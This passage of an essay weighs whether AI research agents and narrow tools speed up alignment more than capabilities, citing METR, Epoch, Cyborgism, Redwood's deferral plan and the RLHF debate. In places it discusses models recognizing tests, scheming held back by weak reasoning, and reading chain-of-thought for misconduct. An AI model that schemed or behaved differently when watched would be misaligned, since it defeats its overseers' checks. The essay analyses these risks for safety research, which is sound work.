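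Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Since neither model matched the original even with this advantage, Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. They add that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

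Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists behind the original projects rejected both results. A related post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls this weakness an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether it will slow AI progress. Companies may make a lot of progress by having agents improve things that are easy to score.

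These tests don't show that agents help alignment more than capabilities, because the difference in results could easily come from the difference in difficulty. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat a single untested idea from someone with at most a day to spend on it, and they could do so by adapting published methods. Epoch's agents had to match a finished piece of research by inventing something. Owen and Bye themselves list open-ended optimization of a defined metric, which is what the alignment agents were doing, among the things AI can already do in capabilities research.

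### Has AI progress sped up, and are agents the reason?

If agents are making capabilities research faster, models should be improving faster too. One measure of improvement is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are. In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

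Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026, after which the loss fell seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year instead of about 0.022. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

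The lines fitted by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham show when progress sped up, but not whether the cause was work by agents, more computing power or better ideas from people. METR's post discusses what further data would help. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an explanation that doesn't involve agents. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's explanation, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power it had accumulated. The break in the trend falls at about the time of a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right, but argues that other explanations should have to beat it.

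Pretraining loss is also only a partial measure of capabilities. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Those are the skills a research agent needs. Two broader capability indexes don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

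In a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR did attribute faster progress to AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and employees, and interviewed about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4.

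METR's tentative guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so agents alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is the closest thing to a measurement of *c*, but it comes from one company and applies to well-specified tasks. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which illustrates how publishing findings about the use of research agents can also speed up capabilities work.

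Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that a different kind of computing power explains a lot of it, namely the processors that researchers use to test ideas. In the model he uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to

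(labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

where labor includes work by AI. If both double, progress doubles, but doubling labor alone makes it only about 1.46 times as fast. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to buy more processors for them. When Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. For the argument about externalities, though, processors that a company buys because it has agents are partly an effect of the agents.

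The timing of recent speedups also raises doubt about whether agents caused them. nostalgebraist notes on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to have been the cause. The change came around the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 acceleration, but it gives AI most of the credit for the current pace.

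In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra compares METR's findings with Anthropic's safety policy and finds the evidence strong enough to act on. The policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is running at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said that it might meet this threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. But METR warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to track.

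I think the evidence makes some acceleration from agents likely, but the size is uncertain.

### What this means for the argument

The alignment study supports the claim that the two kinds of research need the same skills. Chen and colleagues gave a general-purpose model a harness, the surrounding software that lets agents run experiments, share results and submit work for scoring. Very little of this is specific to alignment. The harness already tests each trained model on school mathematics to check that the repair hasn't damaged it. Chen and colleagues have published the code, and if someone made that test the target, the same agents would look for ways to improve models at mathematics.

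The study also shows that alignment researchers can benefit from agents without building a more capable model. Anthropic had already developed Opus 4.8 for other purposes, and the experiment added a harness and some computing time. As Carlsmith suggested, a safety team that works this way adds little to AI capabilities itself. This weakens the argument's second premise as applied to projects like this one, but much less as applied to OpenAI's 2023 plan.

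Existing agents may not speed up alignment research enough to matter. Nobody has measured how much of that research consists of finding fixes for failures that have good benchmarks, but if it were a third, automating it completely would make alignment research as a whole at most 1.5 times as fast. In the earlier example, in which alignment is twenty years away and AGI ten, agents have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as capabilities. If the capabilities speedup *c* is 1.7, the alignment speedup *a* has to be greater than 3.4, and agents would have to take over at least 71% of alignment work, even if they did their part instantly.

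None of these studies measures both speed-ups on a common scale. Chen and colleagues measured how much of a benchmark gap agents closed, OpenAI counted completed tasks, and METR compared rates of progress on an index. As of March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* found it unclear whether productivity gains differed between safety teams and other teams. It recommended that companies track the difference, most easily by surveying their staff and testing agents on both kinds of research. Surveys, however, depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. The paper also suggested randomized trials that compare people with AI, which would take more effort.

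Such a trial could measure both kinds of project in calendar time. A company would list alignment and capabilities projects with similar staff and computing budgets, then randomly choose which teams may use agents. Each team would work until its result passed a test that the organizers had set in advance. If alignment projects took an average of 30 weeks without agents and 15 with them, *a* would be 2. The same calculation for capabilities projects would give *c*. The teams would have to choose their own approach and interpret their own results, because a trial limited to coding would miss the work that agents do worst.

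Alignment projects are harder to test, because an agent might finish sooner by producing a convincing mistake. For some projects, the organizers could train a hidden objective into a model and ask the teams to find it, so they could check the results against a known answer. They would have no known answer for a project on how a more capable future model might fail. The trial would also have to record how much computing power alignment and capabilities research each receive after agents are introduced, because a company that gets equal speed-ups in both may still use most of its new capacity for capabilities.

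## Could narrow tools help alignment without advancing AI in general?

The case against the AI route starts from the premise that AI can help alignment enough to matter only if it is more capable and more general than what exists now. If something narrower would be enough, that premise is false and the rest of the argument loses most of its support. People have suggested software that does a single research task, language models that a person steers by hand, and extra training in the particular skills that alignment research lacks.

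### What OpenAI meant by "narrower"

OpenAI wrote in 2022 that "narrower" systems would be enough, by which it meant systems with human-level ability in the fields that alignment research draws on. It expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems. The candidates were future versions of WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, InstructGPT, and Codex, which wrote code. All three were language models, which OpenAI thought were well suited to the work partly because of their breadth, since they had learned a lot about human values from internet text.

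A system can be narrow because it has few skills, or because it is useful to alignment researchers and hardly anyone else. Having few skills doesn't keep a tool from advancing AI. A program that could only run machine learning experiments would have few skills, but every AI company would want it. The fields in OpenAI's proposal included programming and machine learning, so a system with human-level ability in just those fields could also do much of the company's other research. Leike later argued that automating most of his team's work would take a general-purpose machine learning researcher.

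Another reason OpenAI gave for choosing language models was that they didn't pursue goals of their own. That makes an assistant easier to control, but its owner can still use it to build a better model.

### Tools that do one job

A proof checker, such as the program Lean, tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A researcher can therefore accept a proof from an AI system she doesn't trust, because the checker will reject any false step unless the checker itself has a bug. That makes proof checkers very attractive for alignment, where misplaced trust is the main worry. But the checker confirms only the theorem as someone has stated it. To prove that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, a team would first have to define "helps" and "weapon" mathematically for every text the model could produce, and nobody knows how to do that. As AI gets better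 at finding proofs, more of the remaining difficulty lies in stating vague worries precisely.

Proof checkers can also advance AI in general. They mark proofs right or wrong automatically, so developers can use them to reward a model for correct reasoning during training.

Interpretability software is more likely to be useful mainly for alignment. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside a model to predict something about its state. The probes of Anthropic's Mythos model, mentioned earlier, looked for signs that it had recognized a test. Knowing that a model recognizes tests doesn't make it smarter. But researchers need examples already sorted into "recognizes the test" and "doesn't" to train such a probe, and it may pick up on some other difference between the two groups. They also can't train a probe for a danger they haven't thought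 of. Other interpretability work can also improve capabilities, because a team that finds out why a model fails at arithmetic can use the finding to fix the problem.

Literature search also helps. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested relied heavily on a survey of earlier methods, so a good search tool could have done part of their job. But it would have been just as good at finding papers on cheaper training, and it couldn't have shown whether a method that worked on one model would work on another.

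Many tools that look narrow are general models with a restricted interface. A search assistant that summarizes papers is usually a language model connected to a search engine. Its maker can improve the search engine, but the quality of the summaries depends mostly on the model, which improves as AI in general does.

### Keeping a person in charge

Kees and Janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, proposed using language models without turning them into research agents. They worked with base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Base models at the time strayed from the topic, lost track of long documents, had little sense of their situation and gave erratic answers. Building an autonomous researcher requires fixing these faults, and Kees and Janus thought that fixing them would supply the missing pieces of a dangerous agent. They thought a system that only answers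 questions or carries out orders would be little safer to build, since it would need mostly the same fixes.

They suggested leaving the model as it is and having a person supply what it lacks. Their main example is Loom, an interface that generates several continuations of a text and shows them as a branching tree. The user can go back to any point, ask for more branches and cut off the bad ones. A researcher studying how a safety test could fail might generate twenty continuations, throw away eighteen and develop the other two. Erratic output can be an advantage to someone who needs only one good idea out of twenty, though it is a serious fault in a product that has to answer every customer correctly.

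*Cyborgism* is unusually frank about how the plan could go wrong. The evidence that it worked was mostly anecdotal, including Janus's own account of using GPT-3. Making a tool more useful also tends to make it more like an agent. Kees and Janus compare this to improving the accuracy of a missile. An engineer can refine the missile's shape and the aiming of the launcher, but wind and vibration limit how accurate it can get. To do much better, the engineer has to put a computer in the missile and let it steer. Similarly, a writing tool that suggests continuations would be more useful if it also picked the good ones, and more useful still if it decided what to write about.

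Kees and Janus expected people to be tempted to record how users steer the model and then automate the steering. Loom would make this easy, because it could save a comparison between two texts whenever a user keeps one branch and drops another, and developers use such comparisons to train models with human feedback. Without great care, Kees and Janus wrote, such work would "naturally slide into pretty standard capabilities research".

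They worried most that capabilities researchers might adopt the tools. They hoped a tool for thinking through arguments might favor alignment research, which is more verbal and philosophical, but admitted that capabilities researchers might also benefit a lot from thinking better. To make adoption harder, they proposed avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box. They expected these barriers to work least well for the methods that sped up research most, and were prepared to keep tools secret or abandon the project.

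AI companies have since supplied many of the missing pieces. At a later OpenAI event, a speaker said that models now made few enough mistakes for people to trust them with longer stretches of work, so researchers no longer needed much of the special software they had relied on. A small group brainstorming with a base model therefore adds almost nothing to what the companies already have, and the externalities of cyborgism look less harmful than they did in 2023.

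However, the researcher's own speed limits how much the tool can help. If she spends half her working time reading and choosing between branches, the tool can at most double her speed, no matter how fast the model writes. It is also doubtful that she is "the only one steering", as the proposal intends, because the model determines which options she sees. This may not matter much with a base model that has no stable aims, but it would matter more with a modern agent, which might have some.

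### Improving only the skills that alignment lacks

Other proposals accept general models but try to change the order in which the models gain skills. They usually target conceptual reasoning, which *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) describes as roughly the philosophical kind of thinking people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. Carlsmith considers it the hardest part of alignment research to automate.

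Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out such a plan in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), in which people hand over to AIs nearly all the work of aligning later systems, along with the strategic decisions about how fast to go. The AIs would need strong general capabilities and the ability to automate AI research and development. They would also need to be good at messy conceptual work, foreseeing safety problems, and making strategic decisions when feedback is poor.

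This system isn't narrow, because it must be able to automate AI research. The plan would make its conceptual work good enough at a lower level of general ability. For example, suppose a model can automate AI research at 70 on a scale of general ability, but normally becomes good enough at conceptual work only at 90. People who want to hand alignment over to AI would then have to build a model at 90. If targeted training made a model's conceptual work good enough at 75, they could stop there. Greenblatt and Stastny want to hand over at close to the lowest level that works, because they expect less capable systems to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They think the first such systems probably shouldn't be smarter than the best human experts, and that systems at that level might already work more than 30 times as fast.

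They acknowledge that the plan might speed up AI in general to some extent. They call a rushed handover hugely risky and would much rather have more time. They also mostly assume that someone has separately dealt with scheming, which is a large assumption because they think avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, would instead hold back AI's ability to do AI research. It proposes that an international project have a monopoly on training very large models meant to automate machine learning research or chip design, or to produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could freely build other advanced AI. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI that helps society cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting,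 analyzing policies, reasoning about ethics or finding treaties that both sides would sign. Forethought hopes for narrow superintelligence in these areas, like that of the best chess and Go programs, before more dangerous systems arrive.

Comparisons to chess and Go make narrow alignment tools look easier to build, because those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Forecasts also turn out right or wrong, though sometimes only after years, but no such result shows whether someone reasoned well about ethics. Forethought concedes that outsiders might be able to fine-tune a permitted model to give it prohibited abilities.

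To do empirical alignment work, an agent needs to be able to do machine learning research and engineering, the ability that Forethought most wants to restrict. A permitted model could help officials prepare and perhaps help philosophers think about what alignment requires. But an agent that could design, train and test repairs, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, would fall in or close to the prohibited category.

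### Why the useful skills are hard to separate

The main objection to improving conceptual reasoning is that its absence also holds back AI development. OpenAI's agents do very little high-level planning, and Epoch AI's agents failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Better judgment about questions with no clear answer would help with both planning and invention, as well as with alignment. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an earlier piece on differential progress, observes that in practice most research has implications for both safety and capabilities.

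It is unclear whether anyone can train a model in philosophy alone. Philosophy looks like the safest skill to improve, because few people would expect a better ethicist to speed up model training. But a model that has learned to notice when an argument about personal identity uses a word in two senses can probably notice the same thing in a hypothesis about why a training run failed.

Step-by-step prompting is the main historical example of such a spillover. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) traces models' reasoning ability to this technique, which Wei et al. and Kojima et al. described in 2022. Kojima et al. found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made large language models much better at arithmetic and logic problems. The technique got more out of existing models without extra training, and it could have passed for a harmless way to make them reflect more carefully on,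 say, moral questions.

Developers then began training models to reason this way. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced his team it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Reasoning models made much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming possible.

People remember this example because it led to so much, while many other prompting tricks from the same period led nowhere. It shows that a modest-looking technique can have a very large externality, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The technique also benefited alignment. Because reasoning models write down much of their thinking, people can read it for signs of misconduct, and this became OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave outside their training. Pachocki cites this as an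 example of how alignment progress has been "very intertwined" with progress in AI generally. He adds that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

The objection would be considerably weaker if someone showed that a technique had improved language models at one narrow skill without relying on a more general mechanism that others could apply to other skills. Such a counterexample is most likely to involve factual knowledge, since a model trained on the history of arms control probably won't learn much about training models. But poor reasoning holds back alignment research more than missing facts do.

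Some supporters reply that outsiders are unlikely to advance the frontier of AI anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the project's appeal, which is that it is tractable and that AI companies neglect it.

Better conceptual reasoning could also make AI more dangerous without bringing AGI any closer. williawa argues that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps this from turning into scheming. A model that can't think clearly about its own aims is less likely to turn them into a long-term plan. Proponents of improving conceptual reasoning agree that this risk matters more than any effect on timelines, but they expect the improvement to help safety research more than it helps scheming. Neither side has measured which effect is larger. Better conceptual reasoning also wouldn't make a model honest, so researchers would still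 have to solve that problem before they could rely on its advice.

### What mathematics suggests

If narrow AI could beat general AI at any kind of research, mathematics would be a good candidate, because its rules are exact and a computer can check a finished proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialized mathematics programs reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

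A year later OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with a general-purpose reasoning model, Scientific American reported. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a core team of three researchers spent two months on the final push. They deliberately chose techniques that would also improve reasoning outside mathematics.

General models have since produced new mathematics as well. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography, quantum computing and pure mathematics. The results came from Astra, which was due to become the company's next major model.

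Earlier in the year an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used no software built specially for mathematics. TensorFeed points out that the disproof connects this geometric question to a distant part of number theory, and argues that a system trained only on geometry would have had no reason to look there. This argument is plausible but speculative, since nobody built such a system. Alignment probably needs distant connections at least as much, because its problems draw on machine learning, psychology, security and philosophy.

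Despite these results, a developer can favor one skill to some extent. Pachocki writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better specifically at mathematics if it put more effort there. It chooses not to because it feels more urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. But a model specialized this way would still be a general model with extra mathematical training, and it would keep its other research skills. OpenAI's reason for not focusing on mathematics also combines alignment with AI development, and Pachocki expects both to benefit from the same automated researcher.

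He also says that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to measure. Anyone who wants conceptual reasoning to improve sooner is therefore trying to speed up what these methods do worst. Mathematics, where selective improvement seems feasible, is much easier to score than conceptual reasoning.

### Which alignment tasks could a narrow tool cover?

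A narrow tool can take over a task when someone has already decided what counts as success. The table applies this to some common alignment tasks.

| Task | Would a narrow tool be enough? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Yes | Stating a theorem that captures the property people care about |
| Finding earlier work | Mostly | Judging whether a method will carry over |
| Detecting a known internal signal | Yes, given labeled examples | Deciding which signals matter and whether the probe really tracks them |
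| Finding prompts that trigger a specified failure | Yes, if a program can recognize the failure | Thinking of failures that nobody has specified |
| Repairing a failure that has benchmarks | Partly. A tool can search through settings for a known method | Devising and coding a new method |
| Designing an experiment and interpreting it | No | Nearly all of it |
| Deciding whether a new model is safe to deploy | No | Nearly all of it, though narrow tools can supply evidence |

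General ability starts to matter with benchmark repair. Software could adjust the strength of an existing repair without understanding it, but devising new repairs, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, took a general-purpose model.

Narrow tools have an advantage if they speed up alignment research without speeding up capabilities research. Suppose again that alignment is twenty years away and AGI is ten. If the tools leave the date of AGI unchanged, they have to double the speed of alignment research for the two to finish together, which means taking over at least half the work. Agents that also speed up capabilities research would have to take over 71%, as calculated earlier.

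Nobody has measured what share of alignment research the tasks marked "yes" or "mostly" make up, but it is probably less than half, given how much time Leike's team spent writing code, training models and studying results. If the share were a quarter, perfect tools would make the whole field at most a third faster. Alignment would then take fifteen years instead of twenty. That gain is well worth having from tools that do little harm, but in this example alignment would still come five years after AGI.

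## Does the cost disappear if research agents will be built anyway?

Leike conceded that an alignment MVP might speed up AI development more than it sped up alignment research, but he said this probably wouldn't matter. He expected companies to automate machine learning research whatever his team did, and thought the main obstacle was their models' limited ability. If he was right, the alignment project doesn't bring dangerous AI any closer, and the second premise of the argument is false.

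Leike's conclusion follows only for a team that waits for others to improve the models, because waiting does not bring automation closer. If automation depends on better models, as he assumes, a team that trains one to get its MVP does bring it closer.

### Using an agent, adapting one, or building a better one

Chen and colleagues used an existing agent, so their experiment didn't hasten its development. Leike's reply is strongest in such cases. Even an early critic of OpenAI's plan accepted this reply, writing that if assistants are already advancing AI, people might as well try to use them for alignment.

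Adapting an existing agent for safety work has a less certain effect. A team might collect difficult conceptual questions, find a way to score the answers, and train a model on them. AI companies also want models with better judgment, so one of them would probably develop similar training eventually. If that would have taken a company eighteen months and the safety team does it in six, the company can have the technique a year early. AI as a whole advances by less than a year, because poor judgment is only one of the things that limit agents.

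Leike's reply applies to the extent that companies are already doing the same work, but people usually propose such projects because companies neglect them. If a small team can still find an easy way to improve conceptual reasoning, then companies have missed some easy improvements despite spending billions, which contradicts some supporters' claim that none are left.

A supporter could reply that the project does advance capabilities, but only slightly compared with everything else the companies do. This is consistent, but the supporter is then admitting that the project does some harm, and has to show that the benefit to alignment is larger. Someone could also expect the project to fail, in which case it does no harm but wastes the money and the researchers' time.

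OpenAI's 2023 plan involved building a better agent than anyone had. Other companies might well have built one later, but that could have been three months or three years later, and the developer in front is responsible for the difference. This is the weakest point in Leike's reply, and how weak it is depends on how soon someone else would have built such an agent.

### The evidence that agents are coming

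Much of what Leike predicted has happened. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its staff already use agents heavily. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI later reported a median of $2,400. METR's study of Anthropic suggests the same trend. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) says the field is in the early-to-middle stages of recursive self-improvement and considers this incredibly dangerous.

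Even a company that doesn't care about alignment has enough reason to pay for research agents if they let it improve its products faster than its competitors can.

Still, the hope of solving alignment may be one reason these agents get built. OpenAI writes that it is pursuing automated research partly because this could help solve alignment. That goal could attract researchers who would otherwise refuse to work on such a system, or make regulators more willing to allow it. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes, and commercial motives might be enough on their own.

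OpenAI also writes that these benefits don't necessarily make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing, and it promises to slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough. It treats the pace as something people can choose, and a company that takes this position can't also excuse building its next model by saying that no one could control the pace.

### How much could one developer delay?

If the leading developer refuses to build a research agent, the delay depends on how far behind the others are and how fast they advance without it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of that gap.

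Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of AI capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it will keep growing by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

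Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on the questions, even by accident. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

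Three months is therefore at the low end, but it will do for an illustration. Suppose the leader would build AGI in 24 months and the followers are three months behind, advancing at the same pace. If the leader stops today, the followers get there in month 27, so the leader has gained the world three months. If they slow down once they have nobody to follow, it gains more. Let *T* be the leader's time to AGI, *L* the lag, and *s* the followers' speed without the leader as a fraction of their speed with it. Then

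delay = (*T* + *L*)/*s* − *T*

When *s* is 1, the delay equals the lag. When *s* is 0.8, the followers need almost 34 months, and the delay is nearly ten months. When *s* is 0.5, they need 54 months, and the delay is two and a half years. So a short lag makes abstention pointless only if the followers would have advanced about as fast on their own.

There is some evidence that they wouldn't. One way to follow a leader is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Moonshot and five other Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe it significantly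 shortened their development times.

The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot disputes this and credits the abilities of an earlier model, Kimi K3, to its own architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro is decent evidence that Moonshot can make progress by itself, but the stronger defenses had been in place for only a few months, and nobody outside the company knows how well they worked or what data it had already collected. Followers can also learn from a leader without distillation, because once a product works, they know which approach is worth funding. So *s* is probably below 1, but nobody knows by how much.

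The open-weight lag is also the wrong figure for a single company that abstains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released strong closed models in the autumn of 2026, so if one of them stopped, another would probably take its place before Moonshot did. The lag becomes relevant if all the closed developers stop together, but then the open-weight developers would have no new closed models to copy, and *s* is likely to be at its lowest.

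### What happened with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one case of this kind that people have already argued about at length. It began as alignment research and became part of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his part in developing the method. He had worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 and led the team for part of that time. He intended it as a first step toward more ambitious methods, such as having models debate each other, which also depend on learning from expensive human judgments. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on such judgments was impractical.

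Christiano argued that RLHF hadn't sped up AI by much. Developers could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers, so RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially. As it became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. He expected safety research to contribute a small part of total capabilities progress, because few people do this research and they aren't trying to speed up AI. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

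He also doubted that holding the method back would have gained much time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed. This is called an overhang argument. If it's right, abstaining gains time early on but loses some of it later, and the later progress is more abrupt.

Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that RLHF was most of the difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular models before it. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He doubted that others would have done the work soon, because the only other capabilities-focused company he knew of with a similar training system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He also complained that some defenders had changed their argument, since they had previously told him that their work on RLHF was valuable because it might not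 happen otherwise.

Christiano thought people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that they would have found out by GPT-4 at the latest. He considered it more reasonable to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to count the whole $10 billion.

Once they did this, their disagreement shrank. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano thought this might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated that delay at 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment did, and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at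 least half of ChatGPT's effect, which is at least four to eight weeks on his figures.

All of these numbers are guesses, and the one apparent natural experiment was inconclusive. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Sydney, that was often hostile to users. Commenters suspected that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as evidence that this substitute for RLHF didn't work commercially. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

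Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, if others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities, if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He added that, by the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would also make no difference to AGI, because people would have done it anyway for other reasons.

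This answer is right, and it counts against Leike's version of the inevitability reply. An alignment team that builds a research agent a year before anyone else can claim to have brought help with alignment a year earlier. But AI companies also get help with capabilities a year earlier, unless the team can withhold both the agent and what the team learned in building it. If the team counts the earlier alignment help as a benefit, it should also count any earlier capabilities help as a harm, even if someone else would have built the agent a year later.

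Christiano thought the best argument against the value of his early work was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models. The more ambitious methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He also thought the case for a negative impact rested mainly on safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than on RLHF. This fits the distinction between adapting a model and building a better one.

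### When every developer gives the same answer

The early critic of OpenAI's plan also objected that Leike never explained why inevitable automation would be fine. Even if his team doesn't cause the automation, alignment has to be ready before unaligned AGI is. The critic thought Leike must be assuming that an aligned system takes only a little more work to build than an unaligned one. Otherwise OpenAI would need a large lead and enough discipline to hold back while it finished the alignment work. OpenAI doesn't have a large lead now, and if competitors are only a few months behind, no company can pause for long before one of them overtakes it.

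Applying the reply one company at a time also creates a problem. Suppose three companies could each build an automated researcher by 2028. Each can truthfully say that abstaining alone would hardly change the date, because the other two would go ahead. But if all three abstained, the date might be delayed by years. The three together therefore account for nearly all of the acceleration, even though each company's counterfactual effect is close to zero.

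Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total effect. A commenter on Christiano's essay gave the example of two founders who would not have started their company without each other. Each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so the two effects add up to twice what they achieved. Because counterfactual effects don't have to match the total, a company that correctly calculates its own as zero may still be taking part in something very harmful.

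The companies' decisions also affect one another. If one company announces an automated alignment researcher, its competitors learn that such a system is feasible and have a new reason to hurry. They may then point to the first company as proof that automation was coming anyway.

### If a coordinated slowdown is possible

Leike's reply assumes that without the alignment project, AI would continue at roughly its present pace. That assumption would be wrong if governments or companies might agree to slow down. In that case, if the project didn't build a better agent now, nobody might build one for years.

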